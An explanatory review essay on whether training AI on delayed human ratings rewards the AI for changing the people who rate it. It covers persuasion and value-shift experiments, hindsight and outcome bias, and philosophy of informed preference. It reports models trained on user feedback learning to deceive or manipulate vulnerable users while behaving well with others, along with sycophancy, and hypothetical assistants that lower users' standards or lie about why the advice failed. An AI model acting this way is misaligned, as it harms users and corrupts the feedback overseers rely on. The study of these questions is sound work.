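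The comparison also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, ordinary RLHF optimises one step at a time, and Carroll and colleagues list it that way too. The evaluator may then judge the reply by much the same criteria they started with, as the original Bob does when he scores the AI's first action at −100. In practice, whether they do depends on how far the reply can change them before they rate it. A two-line answer about train times can't change them much, but a long and personal argument might, and weeks of conversation leave much more room for change.

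It is hard to tell from an AI's behaviour which description fits. Sycophancy, for example, is weak evidence that training has rewarded changes in people. Carroll and colleagues suggest that flattery may be a way of winning over the evaluator, which final reward would encourage. But elsewhere in their paper they describe a model that infers what the user thinks and tailors a single reply to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user's message has signalled. The user already held that belief, so the reply can earn a high rating without changing them.

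Replies that change their readers may be rare, but strong selection can still find them, both during training and after it. After training, a developer can have a model write many answers and return only the one that the reward model scores highest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* treats this as another form of optimisation pressure, because the highest score tends to be more extreme when there are more answers to choose from.

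Who gives the rating also matters. Contractors' ratings reward the AI for influencing contractors, which affects users only if the same techniques work on them. When the signal comes from users, the AI is trained to win approval from the same people it might change. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal came from users, and *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes another method that trains a reward model to predict whether users of a live product will react positively.

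### Separating what Ana learned from how Ana changed

Policy C in the invented nursing example told Ana the truth about the course and then persuaded her that paid work does not matter. Her rating rose from 7 to 10. Call the part of a rise that comes from learning the outcome the information effect, and the part that comes from the change in the person the evaluator effect. If Ana learns the outcome first and changes afterwards, the two effects are

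information effect = V(θ0, seen) − V(θ0, unseen)

evaluator effect = V(θ1, seen) − V(θ0, seen)

and they add up to the total rise, V(θ1, seen) − V(θ0, unseen). The other order, in which she changes first, splits the same 3 points differently:

| Order | Information effect | Evaluator effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome first, then change | 2 − 7 = −5 | 10 − 2 = +8 | +3 |
| Change first, then outcome | 10 − 10 = 0 | 10 − 7 = +3 | +3 |

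The rows differ by 5 points because having no job lowers Ana's rating by that much under her original criteria but not under her new ones. The order makes no difference when a change in the person does not alter how much the outcome counts. Under policy D, where the AI lies about accreditation, the information effect is −7 and the evaluator effect is 0 in either order. If an AI had only made Ana more generous, so that she rated everything 2 points higher, the evaluator effect would be +2 in either order.

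Choosing the order that answers the question is more useful than averaging the two rows, because the averages, −2.5 and +5.5, don't correspond to anything that happened to Ana. A developer deciding whether to train on late ratings needs to know how far they differ from the ratings that equally well-informed people would give by their original criteria. For policy C that difference is +8, enough to move C from below the honest policy H to above it. Someone who wants to know whether persuasion had raised Ana's rating before the outcome arrived needs the +3 instead.

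A before-and-after comparison supplies only the 7 and the 10. Ana could have given the same two ratings if the adviser had found her an accredited course that turned out better than she expected, without changing what she wanted. The information effect would then be +3 and the evaluator effect 0. Collecting ratings from a million users like Ana would estimate the average rise more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the adviser had changed what they wanted. For that, the developer needs another kind of rating. Asking Ana after the persuasion but before the outcome would supply V(θ1, unseen), which completes the second row of the table. The first row requires V(θ0, seen), a fully informed rating by criteria that Ana no longer holds.

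### Changes that raise a rating

An AI can raise its later ratings by lowering a person's standards. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained for her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than urging her to keep good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content about it, so she sincerely gives the assistant a high rating.

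The effect can be so strong that the AI gains from doing something that nobody wants. Suppose a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0, and that influence makes them more generous, raising the scores to 25 and 20. The person would rather be left alone both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues use these numbers to criticise real-time reward, which still favours influencing the person because doing so raises every later score. With the same numbers, the final reward over three steps is 15 if the AI never influences the person and 60 if it always does. The AI earns the most, 70, by leaving them alone for two steps and influencing them just before the rating.

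Asking for comparisons instead of scores would help here, because a person who now rates everything more generously will still rank being left alone above being influenced. It would not help with Bob, because his ranking has reversed.

Bob has new aims, and so does Ana under policy C, where she no longer wants what the advice was supposed to help her get. People with new aims may be as demanding as before, but they apply their standards to different goals.

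Attachment can also raise a rating, without changing what the person wants from the advice. Someone who relies on an assistant for company may know that its financial tips lost them money and still give it the top rating, because they are fond of it or fear that the developer will change or withdraw it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* notes in its review of earlier research that training for immediate satisfaction can promote dependence.

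Finally, the AI can change what a person believes about the outcome. Suppose Ana took the worthless course under policy D, and the AI then told her that hospitals were turning her down because of her age. She would know she had no job but blame the hospitals, and her rating of the AI might stay high. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to call such a change in belief a change in someone's reward function, and they suggest scoring the AI as the person would if their beliefs were correct. But they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate beliefs from preferences using ratings alone, because existing methods of learning from feedback mix the two.

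### Why waiting longer or showing more is not enough

More information about the outcome can correct a false belief about it. A letter from a hospital explaining that the certificate is not accredited would tell Ana whom to blame, as long as she trusts the letter more than the AI. More information may also restore a lowered standard. A bad blood test could make Alice worry again if she stopped because the assistant had played down the risks, but it might not if she stopped because she cares less about her health than she used to.

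A person whose aims have changed keeps the new ones however much of this information they get, as Ana does under policy C. Liang and colleagues' guarantee for longer simulations assumes that the evaluator's criteria stay fixed. If the criteria have changed, the rating still settles as the evaluator sees more of the future, but it settles on the outcome's value to the changed person.

Attachment to the assistant also still raises the rating after the user sees the outcome, because the points it adds don't depend on that outcome. The user who lost money on the assistant's tips already knows about the loss, so a fuller account of it would lower the rating only if it weakened the attachment.

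Waiting before asking for a rating can help when a change wears off. In Bob's example, a single step without conspiracy theories restores his original criteria. If the developer always left one idle step before asking him, Bob would judge the whole history by those criteria and score every act of influence at −100. But many changes last, and people who use an assistant every day keep using it while the developer waits for their rating. The AI can keep renewing the change during that time, and users have longer to grow attached to it.

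A longer wait also affects which behaviours training can discover. Carroll and colleagues analyse this in terms of the horizon, which is how far into the future training counts reward. A longer horizon can expose harms that appear late. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks at first but loses users' trust over time, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons in its recommendations. But a longer horizon also allows training to discover kinds of influence that take many steps or earn reward only after a long time. In one hypothetical case, lengthening a recommender system's horizon removes the incentive to serve clickbait but creates an incentive to encourage addiction.

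Developers can lengthen the horizon without intending to. Suppose a chatbot picks each reply separately, choosing the one with the highest predicted rating three months later, and the developer keeps retraining the predictor on data from the chatbot's newest version. Carroll and colleagues show, for recommender systems trained in this way, that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads towards the policy that is best over the whole period the rating covers, even though each choice looks like a single step. They caution that real systems are messier, because users also change for other reasons and predictions are often poor. To the extent that the result holds, a developer who moves from instant ratings to three-month ratings also gives the AI three months in which changing the user can raise its ratings.

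## Do conversations with AI change the people who rate it?

Carroll and colleagues worked out what training would reward if an AI could change the people who rate it. For training to reward an AI for changing its raters in practice, conversations with the AI have to change people, the change has to raise the ratings they give, and training has to respond to the higher ratings. Researchers have mostly tested these claims separately. There is good evidence that conversations change people, but mixed evidence that the change raises their ratings. The evidence about training comes mainly from simulated users.

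### Changes in what people value

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether an AI can shift people's values without trying to. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 200 adults in the United States. Each participant read three dilemmas taken from Reddit posts. In one, the poster was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner in the city they preferred. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the poster and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

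An AI took part only in the second dilemma. Fifty participants discussed it with ChatGPT, 50 with Claude and 50 with Gemini, for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text, compiled from the three models' output, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

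The questionnaire describes a series of people and asks how much the participant resembles each of them, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues grouped the answers under four broad values: openness to change (O), self-enhancement (E, roughly success and status), conservation (C, roughly security and tradition) and self-transcendence (T, concern for others). They subtracted each participant's average answer, because someone who agrees strongly with everything has not revealed any priorities. They then calculated

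personal focus = (4O + 3E) / 7 − (C + T) / 2

The weights 4 and 3 are the numbers of questions about those two values. A positive score means a participant places more importance on their own interests than on their relations with others.

Participants who talked with an AI moved further towards personal focus than those who read the text. The extra shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. Dividing these shifts by the standard deviation of the starting scores gives small to medium effect sizes (d) of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. Participants' self-transcendence scores before the subtraction barely changed, so they had not come to care much less about other people.

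The effect had mostly disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without an AI. By then, the change in each of the three groups was within 0.1 points of the change among the readers. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the conversation temporarily made some values more prominent and probably did not change people's lasting values.

A short-lived shift in a person's criteria can still affect ratings they give before it fades. People usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down right after a reply, when the shift would be near its largest. A rating at the end of even a short exchange might therefore reflect slightly altered criteria, θ1 rather than θ0, though the shift might have faded if the person gave the rating an hour later.

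The conversations in the study took about four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time spent thinking may have caused some of the shift. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers, and people might change more, or less, when discussing their own lives.

The effects of deliberate persuasion seem to last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), which Rahman and colleagues attribute to Teng and colleagues, 53 people rated a set of moral scenarios. They then discussed four with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The chats lasted five minutes, according to Rahman and colleagues. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, depending on its instructions, with effect sizes between 0.74 and 1.58. Two weeks later the effects were larger, between 1.04 and 2.07. The control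 conversations did not change people's judgements.

Those effects look much bigger than the ones Rahman and colleagues found, but the two aren't directly comparable. Teng and colleagues compared each person's judgements with their earlier ones, and measured verdicts on particular scenarios rather than general priorities. The shifts did not extend to how severely participants would punish the behaviour. With only 53 participants, the exact sizes are uncertain. But two weeks is long enough for much advice to have consequences, so a person could learn the outcome and still judge it by altered standards.

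Conversations can change beliefs for even longer, and sometimes for the better. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes earlier research in which people talked with an AI that adapted its arguments to each person. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted two months. The reverse happens to Bob in Carroll and colleagues' example.

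### Do people who have changed give higher ratings?

Some evidence suggests they do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who consulted an AI about conflicts with others. Those who used a sycophantic assistant became less willing to repair the conflict than those who used a less agreeable one. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic assistant mentioned the other party and their point of view less often, which the researchers suggest may be part of the reason.

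Here the assistant that changed people more also got better ratings, but the change may not have caused the better ratings. People may enjoy hearing that they are in the right, and so rate the assistant highly even if it didn't change their view of the quarrel. Comparing two assistants can't distinguish this from a case in which the assistant changes the user's view of the quarrel and the user values the advice more as a result.

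A better test is to compare people who used the same kind of assistant, to see whether those who changed most gave the highest ratings. Rahman and colleagues did this with the 150 participants who had talked with a model and rated it on seven measures, including the quality of its replies, how likeable and intelligent it seemed, and how far they trusted it. Together, these ratings accounted for 7.5 per cent of the variation in how far people's values had shifted. Seven unrelated measures would account for about 5 per cent by chance in a group of that size, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, participants found the persuasive chatbot and the control chatbot equally likeable and convincing, although only one had changed their judgements.

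The most direct evidence against a link comes from Rahman, Cowan and Desai. They asked 240 people with some experience of investing to rank three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Participants then discussed the ranking with an AI that argued for an order the researchers had fixed in advance. After the discussion, they ranked the companies again. The researchers used real market data and chose companies an investor could reasonably rank in any order, so agreeing with the AI did not make a participant more correct.

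For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values, for example by mentioning their job or their stage of life. Separately, for half of them it matched its style to their personality. The facts about the companies, the recommended order and the sequence of arguments stayed the same. Matching the style had no reliable effect. Tailoring the arguments did:

| | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored |
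|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1 to 7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Quality of its responses (1 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Rightness of its ranking (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Likelihood of using it again (1 to 7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |

The first two differences were statistically significant and the other three were not. People who received tailored arguments changed their minds more often and noticed that the AI had influenced them, but they did not rate it any better or worse. The participants who had disagreed most with the AI at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they started further from it, but they were less likely to think its ranking was right. On this evidence, a developer who trained an AI on ratings would not reward it more for tailoring its arguments.

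However, this result leaves room for small differences, which training can make use of. After seeing the data, the researchers tested whether tailoring could have changed the ratings by as much as 0.4 standard deviations. They could rule this out for six of the seven measures of quality and trust, but not for likeability, where the average was somewhat lower with tailoring. A gap just under 0.4 would be hard to detect with 240 people. But with a gap that size, if ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. A reward model could learn that preference from thousands of comparisons.

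The kind of change also matters. Coming to prefer one drug company to another gives a person no particular reason to think better of the AI. In the examples from Carroll and colleagues, ratings rise because the AI has lowered people's standards or given them goals that it can easily satisfy. None of these experiments tried to produce such a change and measure its effect on ratings, and participants didn't learn how their choices turned out. If the investors had learned a year later that their shares had fallen, those the AI had persuaded to care about the long term might have minded less.

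### Ratings of conversations that went wrong

Data from a real service give a partial view of what happens once harm becomes visible. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Sharma, who led the project, and McCain are both affiliated with Anthropic. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might leave people less in control of their lives:

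- reality distortion, where the user may come to hold false beliefs;
- value-judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements over to the AI;
- action distortion, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

The severe forms were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of them, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

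To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the thumbs-up rate in each category with the overall rate. They also looked separately at conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

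| | Thumbs-ups where the conversation carried a moderate or severe risk | Thumbs-ups where there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Above average | Above average |
| Value-judgement distortion | Above average | Well below average |
| Action distortion | Above average | Well below average |

Users tended to like all three kinds of risky conversation. They tended to give low ratings when there were signs that a conversation had actually distorted their value judgements or actions, but not when the signs were of distorted beliefs.

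Hindsight comes closest to working as intended in cases of action distortion. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent messages that the AI had drafted, often to partners or relatives. Some were rejected or blocked, and many regretted the message at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had seen the outcome and could still judge it by their own standards, so they had reason to rate the AI lower.

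In a similar number of cases of reality distortion, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies, for example that the intelligence services were watching them. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most expressed continued belief rather than regret. Such a person may know what happened, blame the supposed conspirators and still rate the AI highly, as in the earlier example of Ana blaming the hospitals.

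The low ratings in these comparisons don't show that actual distortion of values or actions usually lowers ratings. The classifier often recognised such distortion because the user expressed regret, and people who express regret will naturally give fewer thumbs-ups. Users who were harmed without realising it would rarely appear in the category. The figure for value judgements calls for particular caution because the team found no evidence of actual value-judgement distortion in its main sample of 1.5 million conversations.

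Sharma and colleagues also compared different conversations, so they couldn't see how the same user would have rated a different answer, or whether anyone's opinion of a conversation changed as its consequences became clear. People who like to hand over decisions might give more thumbs-ups in general. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the higher ratings for risky conversations could also reflect a settled wish to defer to the AI rather than a preference that the AI created.

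### Does training exploit people who are easy to influence?

The best-known evidence comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), in which Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The four settings were therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice on risky choices, and political questions. The same Llama model also supplied the users' ratings, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did. The chatbot initially behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but within a few rounds of training it learned to deceive or manipulate users where this earned approval.

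At first, all the simulated users were willing to reward harmful answers. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated that part of the experiment with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful answers, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

A short calculation shows why making vulnerable users rarer doesn't remove the incentive. Let p be the share of vulnerable users, and let R_v and R_o be the average ratings that the model earns from vulnerable users and from the others. Its overall average is

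average rating = p × R_v + (1 − p) × R_o

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can treat them differently. The behaviour that maximises R_v is then the same whether p is 50 per cent or 2 per cent. A smaller p gives the model fewer examples, which may slow its learning, but the incentive disappears only when p is zero or the model can't tell the groups apart.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed little change after training, and no difference when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, but these had little effect even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying but led it to manipulate more subtly. Training also increased harmful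 behaviour in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

This experiment shows what can happen when an AI is trained on ratings from people who are already easy to exploit, but it is much weaker evidence about whether training teaches an AI to change people. The vulnerable users in the therapy setting were vulnerable from the start because the researchers had described them that way. The advice setting comes closer to testing this, since the model's words affected what the simulated users did, which affected their later ratings. But the researchers had arranged for users who chose the harmful action to enjoy it, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

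Williams and colleagues also tried longer conversations of up to ten steps. Carroll and colleagues' theory suggests that longer conversations should give an AI more opportunity to influence people, but harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result is not strong evidence against the theory.

No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions. This supports the claim that training can exploit real people's mistakes, but those evaluators misjudged the answers and had not changed their standards. OpenAI thinks that thumbs-up data probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025, but it has not shown that users' standards changed.

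Later work suggests that a developer's full training process may reduce the problem without removing it. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the sort used to train Claude, built to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite answers that would take over the user's judgement, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. When the reward model picked the best answer from larger and larger sets, the share of disempowering answers hardly changed.

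So this reward model did not share the preference for disempowering answers that appeared in users' thumbs-ups, but it did not discourage those answers either. The test relied on another model to judge which answers were disempowering, and that model sometimes classified near-identical answers differently. Picking the best of 32 answers also cannot show what an AI would learn from influencing the same person for weeks.

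### An experiment that would separate the effects

None of these studies varied both what evaluators knew about the outcome and whether the AI had a chance to change them. An experiment that did so would need four groups:

| | Outcome withheld | Outcome shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rater did not have the conversation | V(θ0, unseen) | V(θ0, seen) |
| Rater had the conversation | V(θ1, unseen) | V(θ1, seen) |

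The researchers would recruit people, record their criteria, and decide at random who talks with the AI about a decision and who has an unrelated conversation of the same length. Everyone would then rate the same advice. Within each group, the researchers would again choose at random who learns how the advice turned out. Assigning the conversations at random gives both groups the same mix of criteria at the start, so any later difference between them can be attributed to the conversation.

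Reading across the top row gives the information effect, and reading down the right-hand column gives the evaluator effect. The design also reveals whether the conversation has changed how much the outcome matters to people:

[V(θ1, seen) − V(θ1, unseen)] − [V(θ0, seen) − V(θ0, unseen)]

For Ana's hypothetical ratings of the AI that talked her out of wanting to work, this is (10 − 10) − (2 − 7) = 5. A positive number after a bad outcome suggests that hindsight has become less effective at correcting the rating.

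Such an experiment would need about 100 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an evaluator effect of 0.4 standard deviations, by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a difference of the same size in how much the outcome matters would take nearly 200 per group. Both experiments by Rahman and colleagues had 50 or 60 per group.

It is unclear whether any study has included all four groups. Liang and colleagues' shoppers rated the chatbot before and after learning the outcome, but all of them had used the chatbot, and the researchers had fixed their requirements. Rahman and colleagues' *Deflecting the Value Compass* offers part of the other comparison, because its participants either talked with a model or read a text. The readers rated the AI 0.2 standard deviations lower than those who talked with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the readers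 were rating a fixed text while the others were rating their own conversations, and neither group learned an outcome.

The hardest part would be giving the uninvolved raters enough information. They need to know what the AI advised, but reading the whole conversation might change them too. A neutral summary would reduce that risk, although it might omit something a fair rater should consider, such as a warning the AI gave. People who had the conversation may also defend the advice because they chose to follow it. To distinguish this defensiveness from a change in criteria, the researchers could give a second values questionnaire after the conversation, with different questions, and add a group that received the same advice from an AI that didn't try to persuade them.

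The experiment should collect ratings at more than one point, because a shift like the one in *Deflecting the Value Compass* could fade before the participants learned the outcome, while the shifts in moral judgement that Teng and colleagues found would still be there two weeks later. It would also have to check that learning the outcome does not itself change people's criteria. If bad news changes what people want, the top right-hand group no longer shows how someone with the original criteria would judge the result.

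## Does learning the outcome leave the evaluator the same?

Splitting a later rating into an information effect and an evaluator effect assumes that a person can learn the outcome without otherwise changing. Experiments since the 1970s suggest that this is only roughly true. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, judge the same decision more harshly if the result was bad, and tend to grow fonder of whatever they chose. These effects occur without any persuasion by an AI. Philosophers have raised the harder problem that some outcomes may be impossible to understand fully without changing one's criteria.

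### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once you know it, as more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account, while others also read a sentence presenting one of four possible endings as the true one. Both groups estimated the probability of each ending.

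In one group of students, those who read only the account gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Across all the events and endings, reading that something had happened raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points. The supposed ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won put more weight on the fact that British officers became cautious after early defeats.

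Fischhoff conceded that some of this could be reasonable, because an ending is evidence about the situation that produced it. In a second experiment, he therefore asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and overestimated by 8.7 points. An evaluator with the same bias might blame an AI for failing to warn of something that nobody could have foreseen.

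Replications of these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online replication record, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021 and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons afterwards, the effect was 0.12.

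Reviews of the wider research point to a real but fairly small hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The effect was smaller for real events than for general-knowledge questions, and smaller for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones, so it may be below average for ratings of advice. But studies that tried to reduce the bias did not find smaller effects.

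People can also learn from outcomes and show hindsight bias at the same time. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people estimated values for a set of objects and later learned the true values of other objects of the same kind. They became better at estimating new objects, but also remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. In another study, Fischhoff and a colleague had people predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. A developer who wants to know what users thought before the outcome should therefore record it at the time.

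### Judging a decision by its result

Hindsight bias changes what people think the odds were, while outcome bias changes how they judge a decision even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. Of eight students who were asked whether outcomes should count in such ratings, seven said no, but those seven showed the bias too.

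Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Most participants thought the outcome should count, so their ratings partly reflected a standard they accepted. But the 44 who thought it should not count also gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

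Outcomes also affect whom people trust with their next decision. In another experiment by Baron and Hershey, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for them both, with $20 each for a red card. The classmate could draw from an ordinary deck, half of it red, or from a "mystery deck" with an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. A black card suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, so a classmate who lost the first draw had better reason to switch than one who won it. But among students who read that the classmate lost both draws, 12 became less willing to let the classmate decide for them again and 3 became more willing. Among those who read that the classmate won both, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing.

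Judging advice by its result is often right. Baron and Hershey explain that people can infer from a result what the decision-maker knew, which is especially useful when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them about it. Under policy D, for example, Ana learns something about the AI's honesty when hospitals reject her certificate. Baron and Hershey ruled out this inference in their experiments by telling participants everything the decision-maker knew. Outcome bias is giving a result more weight than it merits as evidence.

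### What outcome bias could teach an adviser

Suppose an AI advises people who must choose between a safe plan and a risky one. By their own criteria, the safe plan is worth 5 for certain, and the risky plan is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails. These values already include any dislike of risk.

If each person's rating equalled the value of what they got, luck would average out. Over many people, a risky plan that works 60 per cent of the time would average 6, and one that works 40 per cent of the time would average 4. Training would correctly favour the first over the safe plan, and the safe plan over the second.

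Now suppose people also subtract 4 points to blame the AI for a failure, or add 4 points to credit it with a success. The average ratings become:

| Advice | Value to the person | With 4 points of blame after failure | With 4 points of credit after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky plan, works 60% of the time | 6 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Risky plan, works 40% of the time | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

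An AI that is blamed for bad outcomes learns to steer people away from risks worth taking, while one that is credited for good outcomes learns to recommend risks that aren't, because the lucky cases score so highly. Rating more cases would not correct either error, since the extra points do not cancel out.

Aiyer and colleagues note that neither their study nor the original had a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the data can't show whether success raises ratings, failure lowers them, or both. Research on auditing has found that supervisors may also penalise caution, as when an auditor's expensive extra checks find nothing wrong. An AI that suggests a second medical opinion could likewise get a lower rating when the second doctor agrees with the first.

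Training on comparisons can go wrong even when evaluators are unbiased. Suppose going without insurance leaves a person 1 point better off in 95 cases out of 100 and 100 points worse off in the other 5. On average, they end up about 4 points worse off, and averaged ratings would show this. But an evaluator who sees one case at a time will usually see a person who saved money. With β = 1 in the preference formula, evaluators would prefer the advice to go uninsured about 69 per cent of the time, so the reward model would learn to score it higher. Comparing two cases can't capture how much worse the rare disaster is, because the evaluator's probability of choosing the better outcome can't exceed 1.

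Liang and colleagues' hindsight value avoids this problem because it averages over possible outcomes, but showing the evaluator a single simulated outcome does not. An evaluator who saw a hundred simulated outcomes of the same advice would be much more likely to notice that five were disasters.

Seeing several outcomes might reduce outcome bias as well. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students judged both the successful and the failed version of each decision, and they rated the two the same in 46 per cent of pairs. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues, whose participants saw only one version, found a larger effect, but the two studies differ in too many ways to compare directly.

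### Liking what you chose

A person who acts on advice usually has to choose something, and the choice may change what they value. In an experiment design that psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them all again. They typically rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews later research and reports that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. People who ask for advice often have such preferences.

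The early experiments probably exaggerated the effect. Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that a person who gives two kettles the same score may still slightly prefer one of them. They tend to choose that one and may score it higher than the other when they rate both again, so the scores can move apart even if the preference hasn't changed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined the results of experiments that control for this problem and still found that choosing changed people's ratings.

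People who follow an AI's advice may therefore judge the result more kindly because they chose it. This bias would raise the ratings of good and bad advice alike. It could still reward an AI for getting people to commit to something, since undecided people have not yet made a choice that they could come to favour.

Asking people what they want can also affect their answer. Kanwal and Tran mention the well-known finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. A questionnaire that records a person's criteria before the interaction may therefore partly shape those criteria, especially if the person had not thought about the question before.

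### Would a fully informed judge still be the same person?

So far, the problem has been how to measure V(θ0, seen), the informed rating by the person's original criteria. This may be hard because people make mistakes when they learn an outcome. Ethicists also debate whether such a rating always exists.

On full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Richard Brandt defended a version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), where he called a desire rational if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly reminding themselves of the available facts. Peter Railton developed a related view in "Moral Realism" and "Facts and Values", both from 1986. Hindsight ratings rest on a similar but more modest idea, in which the person learns a few missing facts and then judges for themselves.

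One objection is that facts have to be presented in some form, and the form affects what a person wants. J. David Velleman argued in 1988 that Brandt had no way to choose one form as correct. A film of an operation and a table of survival rates may both be accurate, but a patient could react very differently to them. If so, there is no single answer to what the patient would want when fully informed. A simulator also has to present an outcome in some form, and evaluators might rate the same outcome differently depending on whether they read a vivid story or a short list.

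David Sobel raised another difficulty in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To compare two lives properly, a person seems to need to know what each is like from the inside, which a written report may not convey. But living one life changes how a person experiences the next. Someone who grew up in a closed religious community may never have thought seriously about leaving, and this is part of what their life is like. Someone who has already lived many other lives can't have that experience. Sobel considered giving the person amnesia between lives and restoring every memory at the end, but doubted that this would produce one reliable point of view from which to compare them.

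Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed version of a person might no longer be someone whose opinion matters to the original person. A person's character affects how they react to facts, and absorbing so many facts and experiences could change that character. A cautious person who had vividly experienced a hundred dangerous lives might become reckless or give up on ambition. It isn't clear why their earlier self should follow the changed person's advice.

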